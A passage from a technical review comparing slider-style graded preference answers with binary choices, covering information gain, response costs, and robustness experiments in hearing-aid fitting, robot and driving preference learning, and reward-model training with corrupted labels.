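where h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) and the average is over the current distribution of Δ. The first term is largest when the program can't predict the choice. The second is smallest when the wearer will find the choice easy. Two almost identical settings make a poor question because the answer is uncertain only on account of the wearer's own noise.

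For a slider with marks, Wilde and colleagues draw samples from the current distribution of the utilities and calculate

gain = sum over marks of the average of P(mark | utilities)·log₂[P(mark | utilities)/P(mark)].

This version is also safer for the Beta likelihood because it uses the probabilities of marks. The entropy of a Beta density, the continuous counterpart of h, falls to minus infinity as μ approaches 0 or 1, so subtracting one such entropy from another can fail numerically.

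On the first question, a forced choice with its own noise gives 0.28 bits of information if the two settings are independent under the prior and σ_f = σ. At ν = 10, knowing only which side a graded judgement falls on gives 0.62 bits, and a five-mark answer gives about 1.1 bits.

The answer format also changes which pairs are worth asking about. Fisher information about Δ is the information about μ multiplied by (φ(z)/(√2σ))², where z = Δ/(√2σ). For σ = 1 and ν = 10, a graded answer gives 3.5 units of information about Δ at a tie and 2.7 when μ = 0.9. Knowing only which side the judgement falls on gives 2.2 units at a tie and 0.03 when μ = 0.9. A program that receives only the side must therefore look for close pairs, while one that receives graded answers can also learn from lopsided pairs.

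In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that very dissimilar options are hard to compare because people lose a common ground for comparison. Their model makes the noise grow with each option's distance from the person's ideal, which favours pairs that are neither too close nor too far apart. None of the likelihoods for slider answers described so far includes this effect. If it holds for sounds, those likelihoods overestimate the value of lopsided questions.

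*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026) used information gain to choose pairs of game-controller vibrations. Each person picked one vibration from a pair and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The rating set the noise of the choice, with a standard deviation of 9.0 for "very unsure" and 0.01 for "very sure". This treats confidence as a weight, not as evidence about Δ. An unsure answer therefore moves the estimate very little, whereas a slider answer of 0.5 pulls it towards a tie. Because the rating isn't known until the person answers, the study used one fixed noise level when selecting pairs. A graded likelihood doesn't need such a substitute, because it predicts the whole answer.

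Information gain is a sensible criterion for learning all the utilities, but a wearer who wants one good setting has little need to know exactly how bad the worst ones are. Nielsen therefore used expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate's utility would exceed that of the current best setting, counting a shortfall as zero. If m and s now denote the mean and standard deviation of the candidate's utility minus that of the best setting, the expected improvement is mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s).

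In the earlier example where the wearer answers 0.9 in favour of v, the untried setting w has an expected improvement of 0.19, while u has one below 0.001. Nielsen's version accounts for the correlation between similar settings, so a near-copy of the best setting scores close to zero. Nielsen also drew the next candidate at random, with probabilities proportional to expected improvement, to encourage some exploration.

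### The price of a slower answer

A graded answer that takes k times as long as a binary one speeds up the session only if it gives more information than k binary answers. Near indifference at ν = 10, k must be below 1.6 if the binary answer just reports which side of indifference the same judgement falls on, and below about 11 if a forced choice has its own noise.

In experiments by Shah and colleagues, the scoring tasks took 1.4 to 3.6 times as long as the comparison tasks, measured by median time. Part of this gap arose because scoring a pair of items requires two answers, while comparing them requires only one. A hearing-aid wearer spends most of the time listening, which both formats require. If listening takes 20 seconds, pressing a button takes 2 seconds and setting a slider takes 6, the graded answer takes only about 1.2 times as long as the binary one.

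Time doesn't fully measure effort, because deciding on a degree can be tiring even when it is quick. Nadagouda and colleagues note that richer forms of feedback take more mental effort, and participants in the studies by Wilde and colleagues found the slider harder to use. A tired wearer may also answer less consistently, and a fall in ν from 10 to 3 would remove more than 60 percent of the information in a graded answer near indifference.

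The slider's advantage over a forced choice can shrink during a session. Early pairs are often lopsided, so knowing how strongly the wearer prefers one setting adds a lot to knowing which one they prefer. Once the program has narrowed the search to a few good settings, most pairs are close and the advantage falls towards a factor of 1.6, so a tired wearer could switch to forced choices with little loss.

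## Experiments on robustness against binary noise models

A slider answer carries more information than a forced choice only if the likelihood describes how people use the slider. Most experiments on this point use simulated people, whose answers usually come from the same likelihood that the program fits. Fewer experiments use real people, and some of those don't compare the slider with a forced choice.

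### Simulated answers from the Beta model

Jensen, Nielsen and Larsen ran the original test in 2011. The hidden utility of their simulated person followed the Griewangk function, a standard test curve for search algorithms, at 101 evenly spaced points between −8 and 8. In its usual one-dimensional form, turned upside down, the curve is

f(x) = cos x − 1 − x²/4000.

The curve has three peaks in this range. The middle one is only 0.01 higher than the other two, and no two points on the curve differ by more than about 2.

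For each comparison, the simulation picked two points, u and v, at random and drew a slider answer from the Beta likelihood, with σ = 1 and a precision ν of 3, 10 or 30. The binary model received only the choice this answer implied, v if it was above 0.5 and u if it was below. The researchers repeated this for 100 training sets and counted how often each model predicted the wrong choice for new pairs.

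| Model | Precision ν | Scale and smoothness of the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Binary probit | Not needed | Estimated from the answers |
| Graded, realistic | Estimated, with the Gamma prior | Estimated from the answers |
| Graded, ideal | True value supplied | Values learned from 500 comparisons |

The ideal graded model learned faster than the binary model at every precision. At ν = 3 and ν = 10, it learned about as fast as a binary model given perfectly consistent answers. The realistic graded model was only slightly slower than the ideal one, and it is the fair comparison with the binary model because the ideal model was given the right ν and the right prior settings. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no error rates. It reports the largest gain in "a certain window of opportunity", which probably means after the first few answers but before both models have learned the curve.

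The design almost guaranteed that the ideal graded model would perform best. The model used the same likelihood that generated the answers, with the same link function and independent errors, so the extra detail in a slider answer could not make the estimates worse on average. The more useful finding is that the program could estimate ν from the answers with little loss of accuracy.

Choosing pairs at random also helped the graded model. About half of the random pairs on this curve have an average answer below 0.3 or above 0.7. Recording only which side an answer favors loses much more of the information in these lopsided pairs than in close ones, so the binary model would have done better with a program that looked for close pairs.

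Thresholding the slider answers could have biased the comparison in either direction. The thresholded answers are wrong less often than forced choices from a probit model with the same σ, which favors the binary model. But real people may choose more reliably than they grade, as workers did in the experiments by Shah and colleagues, and thresholded slider answers can't reflect that advantage.

The simulated person made no accidental slips and had no habits in how they used the scale. The "adverse conditions" in the paper's conclusion are low values of ν. Even if the simulation had included such habits, counting wrong choices would have missed some of them, because someone who moves the slider only half as far as expected still ranks the options correctly. The simulation therefore supports robustness to the assumed kind of scatter, but it does not test robustness to slips or scale habits.

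### A stepped slider against three options

Wilde and colleagues simulated people teaching a car how to drive. Each simulated person weighed ten features of a drive, such as speed, smoothness and distance from another car, and the program had to learn the weights. They ran each method 284 times, once for each combination of 71 sets of weights and four values of the saturation constant α. The baseline was a question with three options: the first drive, the second drive or "about equal".

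The table shows the alignment between the learned and true weights, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a random guess. "Maximum regret" means choosing pairs for which confusing one plausible set of preferences with another would be worst for the person. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on a slider from −1 to 1.

| Choice of pairs | Slider, 10 answers | Slider, 20 answers | Three options, 10 answers | Three options, 20 answers |
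|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Maximum regret | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Random | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Ten slider answers gave better alignment than twenty answers with three options, however the program chose the pairs. The slider's advantage was smaller for the quality of the drive the program finally recommended. When the program chose pairs by information gain, the drive it recommended after twenty answers earned all of the possible reward with the slider and 98 percent with three options. With random pairs, the figures were 99 and 93 percent.

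A noise of 0.1 is low, equal to a standard deviation of 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, which matches a Beta likelihood with ν = 99 in the middle of the slider. In a second set of 160 runs per method, the noise was 0.3, equivalent to a ν of about 10. All methods did worse, and the slider kept an advantage in both alignment and reward, though the paper shows this only as curves. The formats hardly differed in predicting new answers, because a model with a high noise level gives a moderate probability to almost any answer. The slider's advantage also shrank when the driving task had four features instead of ten, since both formats then gave good estimates of the weights.

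These simulations go beyond the 2011 test by giving each simulated person their own α, which the program had to estimate. Some people therefore jumped to the ends of the slider much sooner than others. However, the program already had the form of this habit built in. The simulations did not include people who avoid the ends, favour one side or change their habits during a session.

The three-option baseline also makes an unlikely assumption about how people choose. It treats every preference weaker than half the saturation difference as "about equal". With α = 1, a simulated person would usually answer "about equal" for two drives separated by 40 percent of the largest possible utility difference, whereas most real people would probably pick the better drive.

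### People training a robot

Wilde and colleagues then tested both formats on people, who watched videos of a robot arm serving a drink. The robot could vary the drink, the height and speed of its movement, the position of a pan and whether it carried the drink over or behind the pan. Each participant answered ten questions per method online, plus ten random slider questions that the researchers kept for testing. Finally, participants watched the movement each method had selected for them and rated from 1 to 5 how well it fitted their preferences.

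| Experiment | Method | Log-likelihood of the ten test answers | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 18 people | Slider, information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| First, 18 people | Slider, random pairs | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| First, 18 people | Three options, random pairs | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| Second, 14 people | Slider, information gain | −28.8 | 4.5 |
| Second, 14 people | Three options, information gain | −46.0 | 4.2 |

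Higher log-likelihoods are better, so the slider predicted the test answers better in both experiments, with p-values below 0.001. However, the best slider method did only slightly better than giving each of the slider's 21 marks the same probability, which would score −30.4, assuming natural logarithms. The three-option methods did far worse than that baseline.

The noise level of 0.35, which the researchers had chosen based on a pilot, partly explains this. Even with a person's exact utilities, a program's expected score would be about −27 for ten answers near the middle of the slider, so the slider methods could not have done much better.

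The scores of the three-option methods are harder to explain by a lack of information, because a program with little information should spread its predictions widely and score near −30. The program more likely used a poor model of the coarse answers, so the scores may not reflect a fault in the answers themselves. If people picked an option when their preference was well below half the saturation difference, the program would infer preferences that were too strong and then predict slider positions that were too far out.

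The researchers considered a related objection, that testing on slider answers favours a program trained on them. They repeated the first experiment's analysis with a test set of three slider answers and three three-option answers, using only the first seven training answers. The slider methods still predicted significantly better. But half of this test set was still slider answers, and the paper does not report the score on the three-option answers alone.

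Ratings of the selected movement did not differ significantly between the formats. The three-option question scored slightly higher with random pairs, and the slider scored slightly higher with information gain. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions were enough to find a good movement in such a simple task, whatever the format. The samples were also too small to detect a difference of a few tenths of a point.

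People found the slider harder to use, rating its ease at 3.8 and 3.6 in the two experiments, compared with 4.5 and 4.6 for the three options. They did not find it significantly more expressive. These experiments give no clear reason to use a slider if the goal is only a good recommendation. The case for it is stronger if the goal is to predict how strongly people will prefer one option to another, although the weak baseline makes the size of that benefit uncertain.

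### Hearing-aid wearers with a slider

Nielsen's hearing-aid studies used the Beta likelihood with real wearers, so the answers contained the wearers' own scatter, slips and habits. None of the studies had a binary arm. Nielsen described a comparison with forced choices as beyond the scope of the first study and left it for future research.

In that study, five wearers listened to speech in car noise and made 30 comparisons on each of two days. The program adjusted noise reduction and speech enhancement. For four of the five wearers, the estimated utilities looked similar on both days. Each wearer then made eleven forced choices between the settings that the program rated best and worst. Only one wearer had a significant preference, which required at least ten choices in the same direction. The settings sounded very similar, so this test provides little evidence about the likelihood.

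The next two studies, with ten wearers each, used music instead of speech and larger differences in amplification. After the slider comparisons, each wearer made twenty forced choices between the program's setting and the standard one based on their hearing test, without knowing that the program had tried to find their favourite. These choices are a good check because they don't depend on how anyone uses a slider.

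| Study | Parameters adjusted | Wearers who significantly preferred the program's setting |
|---|---|---|
| First music study | 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Second music study | 4 | 9 of 10 |

In the first music study, all eight wearers had p-values below 0.001, which means each chose the program's setting at least 18 times out of 20. Of the other two wearers, one could not tell the settings apart. The other alternated between liking a rich, resonant sound and a flat, neutral one, and the program never converged on a setting. The average expected improvement, the program's measure of convergence, stayed high for both, which at least indicated that the results were unreliable.

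Both parameters could range from −20 to 20, with the standard setting at zero, and both ended at or below zero in every converged session. One fixed correction for music might therefore have pleased most of the wearers, so a preference for the program's setting over the standard one does not prove that the program found each person's favourite.

The repeated sessions provide better evidence of individual taste. Seven wearers had usable results from both sessions. On average, each wearer's two preferred settings were about 7 units apart, while settings from different wearers were about 11 units apart. The settings the program found therefore partly reflect individual taste, but differences between wearers were not much larger than differences between the same wearer's sessions.

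The second music study adjusted the target gain in four frequency bands, with 17 levels each. Its success rate was higher, but the researchers had left out the wearer who could not hear differences. Two wearers reached very different settings in their two sessions and said the second session had sounded worse, so the researchers used the first setting for the final test. This was reasonable in a clinic, but it makes the success rate look better than a fixed rule would.

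The wearer whose answers had been inconsistent in the first music study took part again and resolved to be consistent. This time his two sessions gave nearly the same result, close to the standard setting, and he had no significant preference between the two in the final test. Changing his approach removed an inconsistency that no noise parameter had fixed.

In both music studies, the program estimated ν during the session with a prior that kept ν above 2, so it never treated slider answers as binary choices. The results show that the Beta likelihood can work with real wearers under these conditions, but not whether thirty forced choices would have worked as well.

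### Wrong labels in reward-model training

Afsharrad and colleagues tested robustness by corrupting the training labels of a reward model. They used HelpSteer2, which has seven levels of preference from −3 to 3, and trained their symmetric ordered logit model using an 8-billion-parameter language model. In one version, they moved a proportion of the labels one level up or down with equal probability. In the other, they replaced a proportion of the labels with levels drawn at random from all seven.

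The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two public tests in which a reward model must score the better of two outputs higher. The last three rows show the Bradley-Terry models with margins, loss weights and soft labels, all trained on undamaged labels.

| Model and training labels | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, undamaged | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| Ordered logit, 25% shifted | 0.828 | 0.673 |
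| Ordered logit, 50% shifted | 0.829 | 0.669 |
| Ordered logit, 75% shifted | 0.808 | 0.655 |
| Ordered logit, 100% shifted | 0.846 | 0.647 |
| Ordered logit, 25% random | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| Ordered logit, 50% random | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| Ordered logit, 75% random | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| Ordered logit, 100% random | 0.532 | 0.452 |
| Bradley-Terry with margins, undamaged | 0.802 | 0.657 |
| Bradley-Terry with loss weights, undamaged | 0.757 | 0.621 |
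| Bradley-Terry with soft labels, undamaged | 0.722 | 0.588 |

With a quarter of its labels replaced at random, the ordered logit model roughly matched the best Bradley-Terry model on both tests. With half replaced, it matched the Bradley-Terry model with loss weights when tested on RewardBench. These results mostly reflect how well the ordered logit model did on undamaged labels with this language model. Nobody trained a Bradley-Terry model on the damaged labels, so the experiment can't show which kind of model is more robust.

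A binary model would probably also have held up. A random label has a 3 in 7 chance of reversing a clear preference, so replacing half of the labels reverses only about 21 percent of these preferences. Reversals are equally likely whichever output is preferred, so they move all choice probabilities towards one half without changing their order. A Bradley-Terry model with enough data would therefore still learn the right ranking.

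The shifted labels are an even milder test. A shift of one level can turn "slightly better" into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, but it never reverses a preference. The shifts go up and down at random, although Afsharrad and colleagues call this noise systematic and say that the learned thresholds absorb it. A rater with a systematic habit would shift labels consistently, for example by always choosing a level closer to the middle. The thresholds might well absorb such a habit if all raters shared it, but this experiment did not test that.

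The scores also vary widely for reasons unrelated to the noise. In the reasoning part of RewardBench, the model scored 0.726 with 75 percent of the labels shifted and 0.881 with all of them shifted. The model trained entirely on random labels scored 0.668 there, although guessing would give about 0.5. Differences of a few hundredths in the table therefore mean little, but the decline under random labels is much too large to be chance.

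Afsharrad and colleagues compared their ordered logit model with a plain Bradley-Terry model on uncorrupted labels. The Bradley-Terry model misranked 433 pairs in RewardBench and the ordered logit model misranked 282, or 35 percent fewer. When it was wrong, the Bradley-Terry model scored the worse output 3.83 points higher on average, compared with 0.50 points for the ordered logit model. They take this smaller gap as evidence that the ordered logit model is less confident when it is wrong.

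The number of errors is more convincing than their severity, because each model has its own arbitrary unit of utility. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordered logit model's scores small, and a model whose scores are all eight times smaller also makes errors that are eight times smaller. Comparing severity would require first dividing the errors by a typical score difference in each model, or converting them to choice probabilities.

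### Strength inferred from other signals

A program can also try to infer the strength of a preference without asking for it. People tend to answer faster when their preference is strong, and they are more likely to agree with each other when one option is clearly better. Kaufmann and colleagues tested both signals against the Bradley-Terry model.

Their simulations contain the most direct test of a misread strength signal. Each simulated annotator had a personal speed that multiplied all their response times, much as one wearer might move a slider twice as far as another for the same preference. A model that ignored these speeds and converted response times into utility differences with a fixed formula did worse than the Bradley-Terry model, which ignored response times altogether. That model would be a viable alternative only if everyone had the same speed and the formula were right.

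ResponseRank, the paper's own method, uses only the order of response times within each annotator and outperformed the Bradley-Terry model. A version that pooled all annotators into one ranking was still slightly better than Bradley-Terry. The loss in performance therefore came mainly from relying on the size of the signal, which was wrong, rather than from using the signal at all. Pooling slider answers from many people risks the same error if the likelihood uses the same link function for everyone.

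Results on real data were more mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model outputs, with four workers judging each pair. They trained each reward model 30 times with different splits of the data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark.

| Signal of strength | Result on RewardBench 2 compared with Bradley-Terry |
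|---|---|
| Agreement among four annotators | 3.0 percentage points higher |
| Stated strength, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points higher, not significant (p = 0.41) |
| Response time | No benefit |

Of these signals, stated strength is the most similar to a slider answer, but its benefit was small. This may be because it had only two levels, which annotators used unevenly, and the method can only rank pairs with different labels. Noise in people's reports of strength may also have limited the benefit. Response times probably failed because annotators also had to explain their choices and rate several qualities, which added time unrelated to the strength of the preference.

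Agreement let the model match Bradley-Terry with about 30 percent fewer pairs. But it needs four answers for every pair, because it is a version of the traditional method of repeating a choice and counting the wins, with four people in place of four repetitions. A developer who already collects four answers per pair can measure agreement without collecting more data, but a hearing clinic with one wearer cannot.

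When the researchers assigned the strengths at random, the ranking method still predicted held-out choices in MultiPref better than the Bradley-Terry baseline, so some of its benefit does not come from information about strength. They think the ranking loss reduces overfitting. The random strengths did not help on RewardBench 2, so the three-point gain there probably reflects the strength information. Any test of a graded likelihood should include a control with random strengths, since a new loss function can help for reasons unrelated to the answers.

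In a smaller experiment, Kaufmann and colleagues used reward models to train simulated robots and a simulated car. The strength signal was the true difference in performance, without human noise. The robots and car tended to behave better than those trained with Bradley-Terry, but with five runs per setting, many of the differences were within the margin of error.

Strength can also come from conversation. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommendation program that asks questions such as whether someone wants to watch a children's film. A second language model estimates the probability w that each item's description fits the answer. The program starts with a uniform Beta distribution for each item's utility, then adds w to α and 1 − w to β. An ordinary binary update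 would add 1 to one parameter and nothing to the other.

After ten questions, the program scored up to 0.27 on a measure that gives 1 when the right item is at the top of the list, 1/2 when it is second, and so on down to tenth place. The best language model that ran the whole conversation scored 0.17. This comparison is between two ways of running a conversation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the graded update. The number w also differs from a slider position, because a value of 0.5 means that the software can't determine whether the item fits, while the person may have a very strong opinion about it.

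### When people can't decide

Binary models can also be wrong about people. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, examine what happens when a program forces a choice on someone whose priorities favour different options. They distinguish conflict, where strong priorities support opposite options, from indifference, where no priority favours either. Their example of conflict is deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare one's mother or a thousand strangers, and their example of indifference is choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag.

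The Bradley-Terry model treats both conflict and indifference as near-ties, in which noise makes either answer about equally likely. Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolved their indecision in other ways, such as always following one priority or leaning towards one side. When the program used the wrong response model, it learned much less accurately on some measures and only modestly less accurately on others. Letting the simulated people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when the report did not distinguish conflict from indifference.

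This seems to contradict the earlier calculation that an "about equal" option gives less information near a tie than an answer showing which side the person favours. That calculation assumed that a forced answer still reflects the person's graded judgement. If an undecided person answers arbitrarily or by habit, the forced answer is largely uninformative or even misleading, and an honest report of indecision becomes more useful.

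A slider lets people report indecision by leaving the handle in the middle, but it doesn't distinguish conflict from indifference. The hearing-aid wearer who wavered between two kinds of sound was conflicted. He found one setting both better and worse than another, which is different from the two sounding identical. The Beta likelihood could only represent his changes of mind as a low ν. A binary model would have had the same problem, so robustness to this kind of inconsistency depends more on which answers the program allows than on whether the likelihood is graded or binary.

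### The noise in each test

The table lists the kinds of inconsistency each study tested. "Uncontrolled" means that real people gave the answers, so any kind of inconsistency may have been present, but the study did not measure each kind separately.

| Test | Scatter | Slips | Scale habits | Binary or coarser comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen, Nielsen and Larsen, simulation | Yes, at ν = 3, 10 and 30 | No | No | Side of the same slider answer |
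| Wilde and colleagues, simulations | Yes, at noise 0.1 and 0.3 | No | Only jumping to the ends, in a form the model knew | Three options |
| Wilde and colleagues, user studies | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Three options |
| Nielsen, hearing-aid studies | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | None |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, shifted labels | Yes, by one level | No | No | Bradley-Terry on undamaged labels only |
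| Afsharrad and colleagues, random labels | No | Yes, at rates of 25% to 100% | No | Bradley-Terry on undamaged labels only |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, simulated response times | Yes | No | Yes, as personal speeds | Bradley-Terry |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, MultiPref | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Bradley-Terry |
| Flanigan and Si, simulations | Random answers when undecided | No | Biased answers when undecided | Forced choices against reports of indecision |
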